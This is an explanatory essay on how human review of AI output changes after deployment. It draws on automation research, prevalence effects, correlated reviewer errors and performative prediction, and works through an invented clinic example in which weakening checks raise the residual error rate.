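# How AI Deployment Changes the Human Work That Safety Evaluations Take for Granted

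## What safety evaluations assume about the people around an AI system

In a pre-deployment evaluation, developers or outside examiners test an AI system before release, either by itself or with users, to judge whether it is safe enough to use. Many systems that pass are then used in offices, hospitals and software companies, where a person is assigned to check their output. Safety then depends on that person as well as on the system. Evaluators know a good deal about the system by the time it is released, but they usually know much less about the person, and they cannot yet know how that person will be working a year later.

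Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a nurse reads each draft, corrects it where necessary and sends it. The clinic's workflow is the sequence of tasks, hand-offs, checks and decisions by which it answers a message. The nurse's reading is a human check, a step at which a person can find and stop an error. Suppose also that the developer found before release that a small share of drafts contain a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose, and that nurses in a two-week trial caught nearly all of these. The share they caught is the check's detection rate. The residual error rate is the share of all messages in which a mistake gets past every check and reaches a patient, and based on these results it looks very low.

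The clinic's managers would be relying on an assumption that the trial did not test. This fixed-workflow assumption, stated or not, is that the workflow around an AI system will be the same after deployment as it was during the evaluation. It is true only if four conditions hold. The nurses have to stay attentive, reading the five-hundredth good draft as closely as the fifth. They have to stay skilled enough to know the right dose without a draft in front of them. The clinic has to keep the check, even after a manager notices that nurses change very few drafts and wonders whether routine replies need a reader. And the volume and mix of cases have to stay the same as in the trial, although a clinic that answers faster may attract more messages.

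Change can also help the clinic. A nurse who has read a thousand drafts may know where the model tends to go wrong, and may catch mistakes that everyone in the trial missed.

### Three kinds of test

Evaluators can test a model alone, with users in a short study, or in a working organisation. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) borrows labels from biology for these settings: *in silico* for testing by computation, *in vitro* for laboratory experiments, and *in situ* for observation where the work happens.

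The usual test of a model alone is a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule that stay the same from one model to the next. For the clinic's model, graders might mark its replies to several thousand stored patient messages. Because no nurse takes part, the clinic can learn from this test how often a draft is wrong, but not how often a nurse will notice.

A short user study can measure a detection rate because real readers check real drafts. It holds constant who the readers are, how much training they have had, how many drafts they see in a session, what share of the drafts contain mistakes, and the fact that they were asked to look for mistakes. A study that includes people does not necessarily measure change over time. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, call an evaluation interactive only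 if it follows exchanges over several turns and occasions. They class an experiment in which volunteers judge single responses as static, like a benchmark.

Field testing of this kind takes place while staff leave, managers change targets and patients learn that replies now come within the hour. If it runs for long enough, it can pick up changes in the workflow that the other tests exclude, but relying on a one-month pilot still means assuming that the following years will resemble that month. Field results are also harder to attribute to the model than benchmark results are. If fewer wrong doses reach patients in June than in January, the cause may be the model, a new head nurse or a quieter month.

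Evaluators mostly examine technical artefacts in isolation, according to a review of current practice that Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described at a June 2024 workshop, covered in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed that people tend to measure what is easy to measure, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University cited cost as another reason. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, when people do take part in safety tests, it is often as red-teamers, who deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Red-teaming is a good way to learn what a malicious user could achieve, but it offers little information about how a conscientious user, such as a nurse at the end of a long shift, would use the system.

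### Human review as a safeguard

Developers recommend human review, often in the product itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects the wording of industry guidelines, policy recommendations and on-screen messages, which instruct users to "review" claims and "double-check" for mistakes. Chatbot companies disclose that the system can be wrong and advise users to check important information. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, stop to ask the user for approval as they go. Lawmakers rely on the same safeguard, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

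Mitchell and colleagues object that this puts nearly the whole burden on users, who mostly lack the means to carry it. Their paper is a position paper, and the phrases it collects are advice to users. The phrases show that companies make the developer responsible for the quality of the output and the user responsible for catching the remaining errors. No one is responsible for finding out whether the user's checking is as good in the second year as it was in the first week. The fixed-workflow assumption mostly enters safety evaluations this way, without being stated, and the phrases do not establish that any developer wrote a particular detection rate into a safety assessment.

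### Earlier work on automation

Engineers faced the same difficulty long before language models. In 1951 Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines), proposed dividing a job into functions and giving each to the operator or the machine, whichever performs it better. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives the method's nickname as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The method treats a job as a list of separable parts, so an engineer who thinks this way can hand one part to a machine and expect the others to stay the same.

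*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation changes the work of human operators in chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Once a plant runs automatically, the operator has two jobs left, which are to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not. Because the designer has automated everything that was easy to specify, the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate.

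Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the state of the plant, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

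Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She added that operators will not monitor a machine well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem arises when managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator must then judge decisions that, by the managers' own reasoning, are beyond the operator's judgement.

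The same paper also bears on the other two parts of the fixed-workflow assumption, that the mix of cases stays the same and that people follow the official workflow. Bainbridge noted that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts, and that an operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. She also included an anecdote about a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

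Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and from acquaintance with particular plants, not from an experiment of her own. Some of the paper concerns a physical feel for timing, which has no close counterpart in reading a draft. Its points about knowledge and attention apply more readily to the clinic. They also imply that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because frequent alarms keep operators in practice.

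*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) uses this kind of reasoning to criticize Fitts's method. It argues that counting who does what fails because automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines", so a machine cannot replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. In the clinic, a nurse who writes a reply from scratch has to open the patient's record, recall the last visit and decide what matters, but one who reads a finished reply can skip these steps and still produce a sensible-looking answer. The automation was supposed to remove the typing, but it also removed the occasion for thinking about the patient. Fitts's list has defenders, who consider it a good enough approximation to the main pattern in automation and point out that the 1951 report already described several of the problems that Bainbridge made famous.

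*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) recorded the steps workers took on the same tasks and scored how closely their sequences matched. Among people working without AI, the match was 84.0%. When workers let AI tools carry out whole tasks, their match with that group fell to 40.3%, as they shifted from building things to reviewing and debugging the AI's work. They were also 17.7% slower than people without AI, while workers who used AI to assist with parts of the work were 24.3% faster. Workers chose their own tools, and only about a quarter of the recorded workflows involved AI, so the two groups of AI users may have differed in other ways. The study is good evidence that the human part of a job changes as soon as AI takes over the rest, but it covered only single tasks, so it doesn't show how well people review AI's work after months of doing so.

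A machine's score on a task can become meaningless when the task is no longer needed. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of ways to evaluate AI assistants, includes the example of a robot lamplighter. A robot that carried a ladder from post to post and lit each gas lamp would have done very well on any test of lamplighting, but electric street lighting would have made it useless.

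People can also adapt to new technology in ways that improve their work. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as imagined by designers and managers from work as done, and they regard the difference as unavoidable and often beneficial. One of their examples comes from a study of operating theatres in which anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. The display as delivered did not let the teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure. So before each operation technicians labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and opened one particular window, and the staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. An evaluation that assumed people would use the equipment as its designers expected would have understated how well the teams could work with it. *How Practitioners Adapt to Clumsy Technology*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes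 new technology as entering work that is already going on, after which people settle into new practices. Whether the new practices catch more errors than the old ones has to be measured in each case.

Research on fairness in machine learning calls this oversight the "ripple effect trap", the failure to see how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system that receives it. The standard example is a court that begins to use risk scores. Judges may defer to a score because a number looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it, and their response may change once scores are routine. A score for dangerousness can also shift the purpose of the decision towards keeping dangerous people locked up, possibly at the expense of rehabilitation, which is not scored. A designer who made the formula itself fair would still not know whether the court's decisions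 had become fairer.

### Criticism of current AI evaluations

Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar criticism of how today's AI models are tested. They point out that most evaluations consist of single prompts and single responses, although people use these systems over many turns and many days. They also point out that most evaluations treat all users as the same, and that most measure what a model can do rather than how it affects people. Detecting manipulative language in a response, for example, does not establish that the language changed anyone's decision. Similarly, counting the wrong doses in drafts does not show how many of them nurses let through.

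Part of this rests on observation. The paper cites work in which models began to express human-like desires only after several turns of conversation, so a test of first responses would have missed the behaviour. The claims about slow changes in people rest more on plausible cases, such as a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. The paper is also about harm to users, including emotional dependence and manipulation, so applying its argument to workplace checks is an inference. That inference seems fair with respect to time, since a reviewer's habits also form over repeated sessions, but evidence about companions can't be used to predict what a clinic's nurses will miss.

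*Reality Check*, by Schwartz and colleagues, addresses the workplace more directly. It separates first-order effects, the immediate outputs of a system, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of its use, including shifts in user behaviour and changes to the workforce. Benchmarks are designed to measure first-order effects. Schwartz and colleagues consider their greatest weakness to be that they cannot account for how people interpret an output and act on it. This is hard to dispute as a point about benchmark design, because a test that involves no people gives no information about how they behave. But *Reality Check* is a position paper without new data, and it does not estimate how large the missing effects are or how often they make a deployed system more or less safe than its test suggested.

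Later proposals focus on evaluating the workflow itself. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, warn that an organisation cannot tell from the usual evaluations whether AI has created value or merely moved a burden to another part of the workflow. Their example is a railway operator that wants software to rank job applicants for safety-critical control-room posts. Its managers want to know whether the tool creates rework for their staff, and whether employees are relying on it too much and losing critical skills. A ranking-accuracy score measures neither. The example illustrates a method and includes no results from a deployment. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) lists in more detail what to record, including the points at which workers review, authorise or override what an AI system has done. Those points can move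 or disappear even when totals such as headcount stay level.

Defenders of fixed tests reply, with good reason, that comparing two models requires keeping everything else the same, and several critics agree. If the clinic tries one model in January with rested nurses and another in June with tired ones, it cannot tell whether the models or the nurses caused a difference in results. Margaret Mitchell, first author of *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, told the National Academies workshop that benchmarks are useful for improving a system quickly and for comparing it with earlier versions and with rivals. Automated tests are also cheap enough to repeat after every small change. Ibrahim and colleagues call controlled test sets a necessary starting point and think static tests work well for finding toxic or illegal content. They add that once an experiment has linked a pattern in a model's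 behaviour to a harm in people, evaluators can go back to testing for the pattern alone. Developers also have a practical reason to use fixed tests, since the same model may go to one clinic with two careful readers and another with none, and no single workflow represents both.

A fixed test shows which model leads to fewer dangerous replies with a given set of messages and readers. That is worth knowing before a purchase, and a large enough improvement in the model could make up for a good deal of careless reading. The result is less reliable as a forecast, even of which model will do better in the clinic. It will hold there if the nurses keep reading both models' drafts equally well. But Bainbridge's operators watched a machine less closely the longer it had worked without trouble. If nurses do the same, they will be more likely to miss the mistakes of the model that makes fewer.

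## How a changed workflow alters the error rate: a worked calculation

In a process with two checks, an error takes effect only if both checks miss it. Let e be the share of cases that contain an error when they reach the reviewer, d the reviewer's detection rate, and c the share of the remaining errors that the second check catches. The residual error rate r is then

r = e(1 − d)(1 − c)

and over N cases the number of errors that take effect is N × r.

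### An invented example

Suppose that junior staff at a clinic used to draft the replies to patients, and that 5% of their drafts contained a wrong dose. A nurse caught 80% of these mistakes, and a pharmacist who read the replies after the nurse caught half of the rest. The clinic sent out 5% × 20% × 50% = 0.5% of its replies with a wrong dose. A language model makes the mistake in only 2% of its drafts. If the nurse and the pharmacist still catch the same share of mistakes, the error rate in the replies sent out will fall to 2% × 20% × 50% = 0.2%. The managers buy the model to write the drafts based on that forecast.

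A year later the nurses, who rarely see a bad draft any more, catch only 30% of the mistakes. The managers have also dropped the pharmacist's reading because it seldom found anything. All of these numbers are invented. The table shows how each change affects the error rate.

| Process | e | d | c | r | Wrong replies per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 5% | 80% | 50% | 0.5% | 50 |
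| AI, as forecast | 2% | 80% | 50% | 0.2% | 20 |
| AI, pharmacist's check dropped | 2% | 80% | 0% | 0.4% | 40 |
| AI, nurses' detection falls | 2% | 30% | 50% | 0.7% | 70 |
| AI, both changes | 2% | 30% | 0% | 1.4% | 140 |

The final error rate is seven times the forecast and nearly three times what it was before the clinic bought the model. If the nurses had stayed as careful as they were, the rate would have been lower than before the purchase, even without the pharmacist. The effects of the two changes multiply, because the nurses now miss 3.5 times as many mistakes and the pharmacist no longer catches half of what they miss. The same drop in detection rate increases missed errors by a larger factor when the check was very good to begin with. If a reviewer's detection rate slips from 99% to 95%, five times as many errors get through.

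If faster replies triple the number of messages from 10,000 to 30,000, the clinic sends out 420 wrong replies, up from 50. Even the forecast rate of 0.2% would produce 60. A regulator who counts injuries therefore needs to look at N × r, although r is what matters to a patient with one question. The formula leaves out what would have happened without the AI to the patients who sent the extra 20,000 messages, some of whom might have come to harm waiting for an answer.

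With d at 30% and no second check, the AI beats the old process only if e × 0.7 is less than 0.5%, which requires an e below about 0.71%. The chance that an error goes undetected has risen from 10% to 70%, so the model has to make fewer than a seventh as many errors as the junior staff did. With e at 2%, it makes two-fifths as many. To keep the total number of wrong replies from rising when the volume triples, e would have to be below about 0.24%.

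### Rarer errors are harder to notice

The example treats e and d as independent, but psychologists have found that one affects the other. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

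In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at one hospital. They did this over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and no patient was waiting, which might have been expected to make them less careful and so miss more cancers.

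Most of the effect seems to come from people wanting more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants set a much stricter threshold for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. A nurse affected in this way could still recognise a wrong dose, but would let more doubtful doses through without opening the patient's record. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to attention drifting from the task.

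The effect may well be smaller in the clinic. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which is feedback few workplaces give. They also found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting more extreme results. And participants in these experiments searched images, whereas a nurse can check a dose against a written record.

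The prevalence effect does not usually cancel the benefit of having fewer errors. In the mammography study, cancers became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose 2.5 times, so missed cancers fell from 6 per 100 cases to 0.3. At very low frequencies, the effect may outweigh the benefit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the items had appeared exactly 1% and 0.15% of the time, players would have missed about 8 of the more common items and 11 of the rarer ones in every 10,000 bags. This calculation is rough, and the rare items may also have been harder to see.

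For a safety evaluation, the larger problem is that trials often contain far more errors than real work does. Evaluators do this because at a 2% error rate a nurse would have to read 5,000 drafts to encounter 100 mistakes. But an evaluator who relied on the laboratory session in the mammography study would have forecast a detection rate of 88%, whereas the radiologists achieved 70% at work. That forecast would have understated missed cancers by a factor of 2.5, even before any habit had time to form.

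### Two checks can miss the same errors

In the formula, c is the share of errors missed by the first check that the second check catches. A trial that gives the second reader drafts that haven't been through the first check measures the share of all errors that the reader catches. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the difference for a radiologist assisted by cancer-detection software. The probability that both miss a cancer is the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

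For example, suppose that two readers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses were independent, 4% of errors would get past both. Now suppose that half the errors are obvious, so that each reader misses 5% of them, and half are subtle, so that each misses 35%. Each reader still misses 20% overall, but 6.25% of errors get past both, even if the two never speak to each other, because most of the errors the first reader misses are subtle. The second reader would catch 80% of all errors but catches only about 69% of those the first reader missed.

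Readers who share information can do worse. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) describes a study in which observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse's check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 36 of those checks (1.0%) were independent, and in 92.5% the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. Required double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Nurses who double-checked when the rules did not require it made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in other ways.

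*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulates what happens when AI reviewers copy the answer they are reviewing. One agent proposes an answer and three review it. Each is right 90% of the time on its own, and their errors overlap slightly. When the reviewers judge for themselves, all three approve a wrong proposal 10.1% of the time. When each has an 80% chance of copying the proposer, all three approve a wrong proposal 59.6% of the time, and the majority decision is wrong in 9.64% of cases, almost as often as a single agent would be. Hiding the proposal until the reviewers have committed to an answer brings the error rate back to 3.52%. This would not prevent errors that the agents share for other reasons, such as common training data.

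Such shared errors are a problem if the clinic replaces its pharmacist with a second model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a more accurate second model is not necessarily more independent. Agreement between models can therefore mislead an evaluator. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges compared two systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better when each vote counted as separate evidence, but not after a correction for votes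 on the same examples.

### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

Economists have long had a version of this problem. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. In the best-known case, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, partly because workers and firms had not expected the inflation. If a government accepted permanently higher inflation to keep unemployment down, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment would disappear.

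The nurses' 80% detection rate is a pattern of the same kind. They caught that share of errors when junior staff wrote the drafts and one draft in 20 was wrong. Lucas's remedy was to model what people know and want, then work out how they would act under the new policy. For the clinic, that means asking why the nurses read carefully and whether those reasons will still apply. The critique does not establish whether detection will fall, or by how much.

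Machine-learning researchers have stated the problem in terms of a model's expected loss. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the outcome they are meant to predict. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, for instance, and the higher rate makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying a model θ, and ℓ for the loss on a single case. They then define two averages:

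- Performative risk, PR(θ), is the average of ℓ for model θ over cases drawn from D(θ), the conditions that the model itself creates.
- Decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), is the average of ℓ for model θ′ over cases drawn from D(θ), the conditions that another model created.

If the old drafting process counts as a model, the clinic's forecast of 0.2% is a decoupled risk, because it was calculated for the new system under the old conditions. The 1.4% is the new system's performative risk. A pre-deployment evaluation usually estimates the decoupled risk, but patients are exposed to the performative risk.

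A simplified version of the paper's coin example, with illustrative numbers, shows that a forecast can match the outcomes it produces without having the lowest possible error. A coin lands heads 70% of the time when nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast adds 2 points to the chance of heads for every 10 points by which it exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70%, which matches the old data, therefore raises the true chance to 74%. If the forecaster keeps updating, the forecast settles at 75%, where it matches the coin. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. A forecast of about 83% would have a lower average squared error, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a clinic that keeps re-measuring and adjusting could settle on an arrangement that suits the conditions it has created, even though another would let fewer errors through.

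The framework assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same conditions. This is a limitation for human checks, because a nurse's detection rate may be different in the twelfth month than in the first, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Models of workflows that keep changing

Several papers from 2026 model this kind of gradual change. Their numbers follow from assumptions about learning and incentives and are not estimates for any real workplace.

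In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) consider an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. Practice keeps the staff skilled but slows down the work. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from every error, yet it still chooses less practice when the checker is more informative. With the least informative of three checkers, it detects 86.8% of errors while the checker is working and 75.0% when the checker first becomes unavailable. With the most informative one, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

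Over a long history that includes interruptions, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the least informative checker. During interruptions, however, it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether the best checker is the better choice depends on when errors occur. Gan and Gan assume that errors arrive at a constant rate, but a software change might disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time.

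Retraining may also come too late. If staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation has to start with 37% more capability than it needs. A quicker remedy is to lower the threshold for raising a concern. When staff in the model accept false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, their detection rate at the start of an interruption rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. People tend to raise this threshold when errors are rare.

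*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who hands more tasks to an AI whenever it outperforms them. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at a single level, but if the person adjusts the share according to results, there are two stable outcomes, high skill with no delegation and low skill with full delegation. People who start out only slightly apart can end up at opposite extremes, and a more capable AI leads more of them to low skill. In the model, AI can also improve performance at first and worsen it in the long run, but only compared with a person without AI, who eventually reaches perfect skill and so must outperform any imperfect AI.

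Reviewing can also build skill. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models work with three stages, each with its own AI and its own specialist, where only one review is possible at a time. Reviewing can improve the specialist, which raises d, and a corrected error can improve the AI, which lowers e. Sending each review to the stage with the least accurate AI yields about 11% more successful work, after costs, than spreading reviews at random. These results are optimistic partly because the model leaves out forgetting. Its best policy also stops reviewing, apart from a possible last review, once every AI has improved as far as it can, even though each stage is still wrong 10% of the time and 27% of the finished work therefore fails. At that point a review costs more than it is expected to gain, because the only loss the model counts from a failure is the lost output.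 If a failure could also injure a patient, the same calculation might favour continuing to review.

A second simulation in Wang's paper models an organisation that repeatedly chooses among three workflows based on sampled errors. When conditions are stable, an organisation that keeps all past evidence averages a net value of 0.480 per task, compared with 0.452 for one that starts afresh each round. When a previously poor workflow becomes the best one halfway through, the organisation that keeps everything stays with its old choice and again averages 0.480, while one that discards old evidence averages 0.583. Evidence from a pre-deployment trial can likewise delay a change that newer results would support.

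### When better AI outweighs weaker checking

The AI leaves fewer errors per case if it lowers e by a larger factor than it raises the share of errors that slip past every check. Real workflows can meet this condition with fewer human readings. Heydari cites the MASAI mammography trial, in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read an examination. The radiologists' workload fell by 44.3% compared with two readers and no AI, and they detected cancer at a similar rate. The trial does not show how well those radiologists will read after years of working this way.

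A sufficiently accurate AI passes the test even if reviewers catch none of its errors, because r cannot exceed e as long as reviewers don't add mistakes of their own. If the clinic's model made errors in 0.4% of drafts, the error rate would be below the old 0.5% even if nobody read the drafts. This guarantee covers only the number of errors, so a model that made fewer but more dangerous mistakes could still do more harm.

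The clinic should compare its results with what the old process achieved when its staff were still practiced at it, not with how the same nurses would manage if the model were switched off today. The second comparison can hide a decline in performance. Heydari gives an example in which people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while their performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 points to 15, although the work has become worse.

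Before release, an evaluator can estimate e quite well if the test cases resemble the clinic's. A user trial gives a starting value for d if mistakes are about as rare in the trial as they will be at work. To measure c, the evaluator has to give the second reader the errors that the first one missed. The managers decide whether to keep the second check, and they can commit to keeping it. N depends on patients.

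Since d is likely to change, the evaluator can work out how far it can fall before the clinic is worse off. With e at 2% and an old residual rate of 0.5%, the nurses need to catch at least 50% of the mistakes if the pharmacist still catches half of the rest, and at least 75% if the pharmacist no longer checks. If the clinic later finds that its nurses catch 60%, it still needs the pharmacist's check.

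## Why people miss the errors of a reliable machine

A nurse's detection rate can fall even if the nurse's skill stays the same and mistakes don't become rarer, because people pay less attention to a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call this reduced monitoring automation complacency. An example is a nurse who skims a draft because the last few hundred were fine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system failed to flag, despite contrary evidence. An example is a nurse who sends a draft despite seeing a lower dose in the patient's record.

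Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. Suppose the clinic adds software that highlights doubtful doses. The nurse makes an omission error by missing a wrong dose because the software didn't highlight it, and a commission error by changing a correct dose to a wrong one because the software did. To avoid both, the nurse has to check doses the software hasn't highlighted and question the highlights that do appear.

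### How other tasks draw attention away

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

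After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. The participants could evidently see the failures, but missed them when steering and fuel management competed for their attention.

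The constant automation included a version that was consistently poor, so people may stop checking a machine because its performance is steady, not only because it is good. A machine whose performance varies gives them a reason to keep checking. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) used a computer simulation of learning to reproduce the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time. A simulated network has no motives, so the same pattern in people need not be a sign of laziness.

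If nurses in the clinic's trial sit in a quiet room and only read drafts, the trial tests them under the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency. At work, the same nurses also answer the telephone and see patients. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar conflict for users of AI agents, who must pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and judging whether its steps are safe.

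A rival explanation is that people miss errors because they have too little to do. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload drops, so an operator with an easy job has less attention available when something goes wrong. The 1993 result counts against this theory, because people with the fewest tasks did best, although their sessions lasted only half an hour. If competing tasks cause the misses, the clinic should relieve nurses of other work while they read drafts, but if low workload causes them, doing so could make nurses miss more errors.

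### Omission and commission errors in the same experiment

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias, which tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without it. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

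The aid correctly announced 88 of 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave instructions that the instruments contradicted on the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one of them followed none.

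The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong about roughly one event in five. This calculation assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as heavily and that all mistakes are equally serious.

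The students thought the aid detected about 81% of events, but it detected 94%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right, so overconfidence in the aid does not easily explain the result. However, students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. Asking nurses how much they trust the model may therefore be a poor way to find out how closely they read its drafts.

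### Experts, training and instructions

In a 2010 review of research on complacency and bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap because in both cases a person gives too little attention to information that would expose the machine's error. The person may never look at it, or may look without taking it in. In their account, how likely this is depends on the person, the situation and the automation, and it changes with experience. Skipping a check becomes easier each time someone does it and nothing bad happens, and harder after they encounter a failure.

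The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. It also concluded that automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions could not prevent it.

Tests with professional pilots support the point about experts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to the false message. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. These flights had no comparison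 group, but Aviation Today cites a separate study in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

The evidence on training is less bleak than the review's conclusion suggests. In a second experiment, Skitka's team tested 144 students, a third of them working alone and the rest in pairs. The team told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. It taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction.

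Students who had the errors explained to them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students who had learned only that they could verify. Telling students that they must verify had no reliable effect, and neither did the word on the screen or a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because a wrong instruction can remind people of their training, but nothing reminds them when the machine fails to announce an event.

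Many safeguards for AI output resemble the measures that failed in this experiment. A notice telling users to check important information is much like the word "Verify", and a second reader is like a second crew member. Showing the clinic's nurses examples of the model's wrong doses might work better, although the students who received the more useful training still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions.

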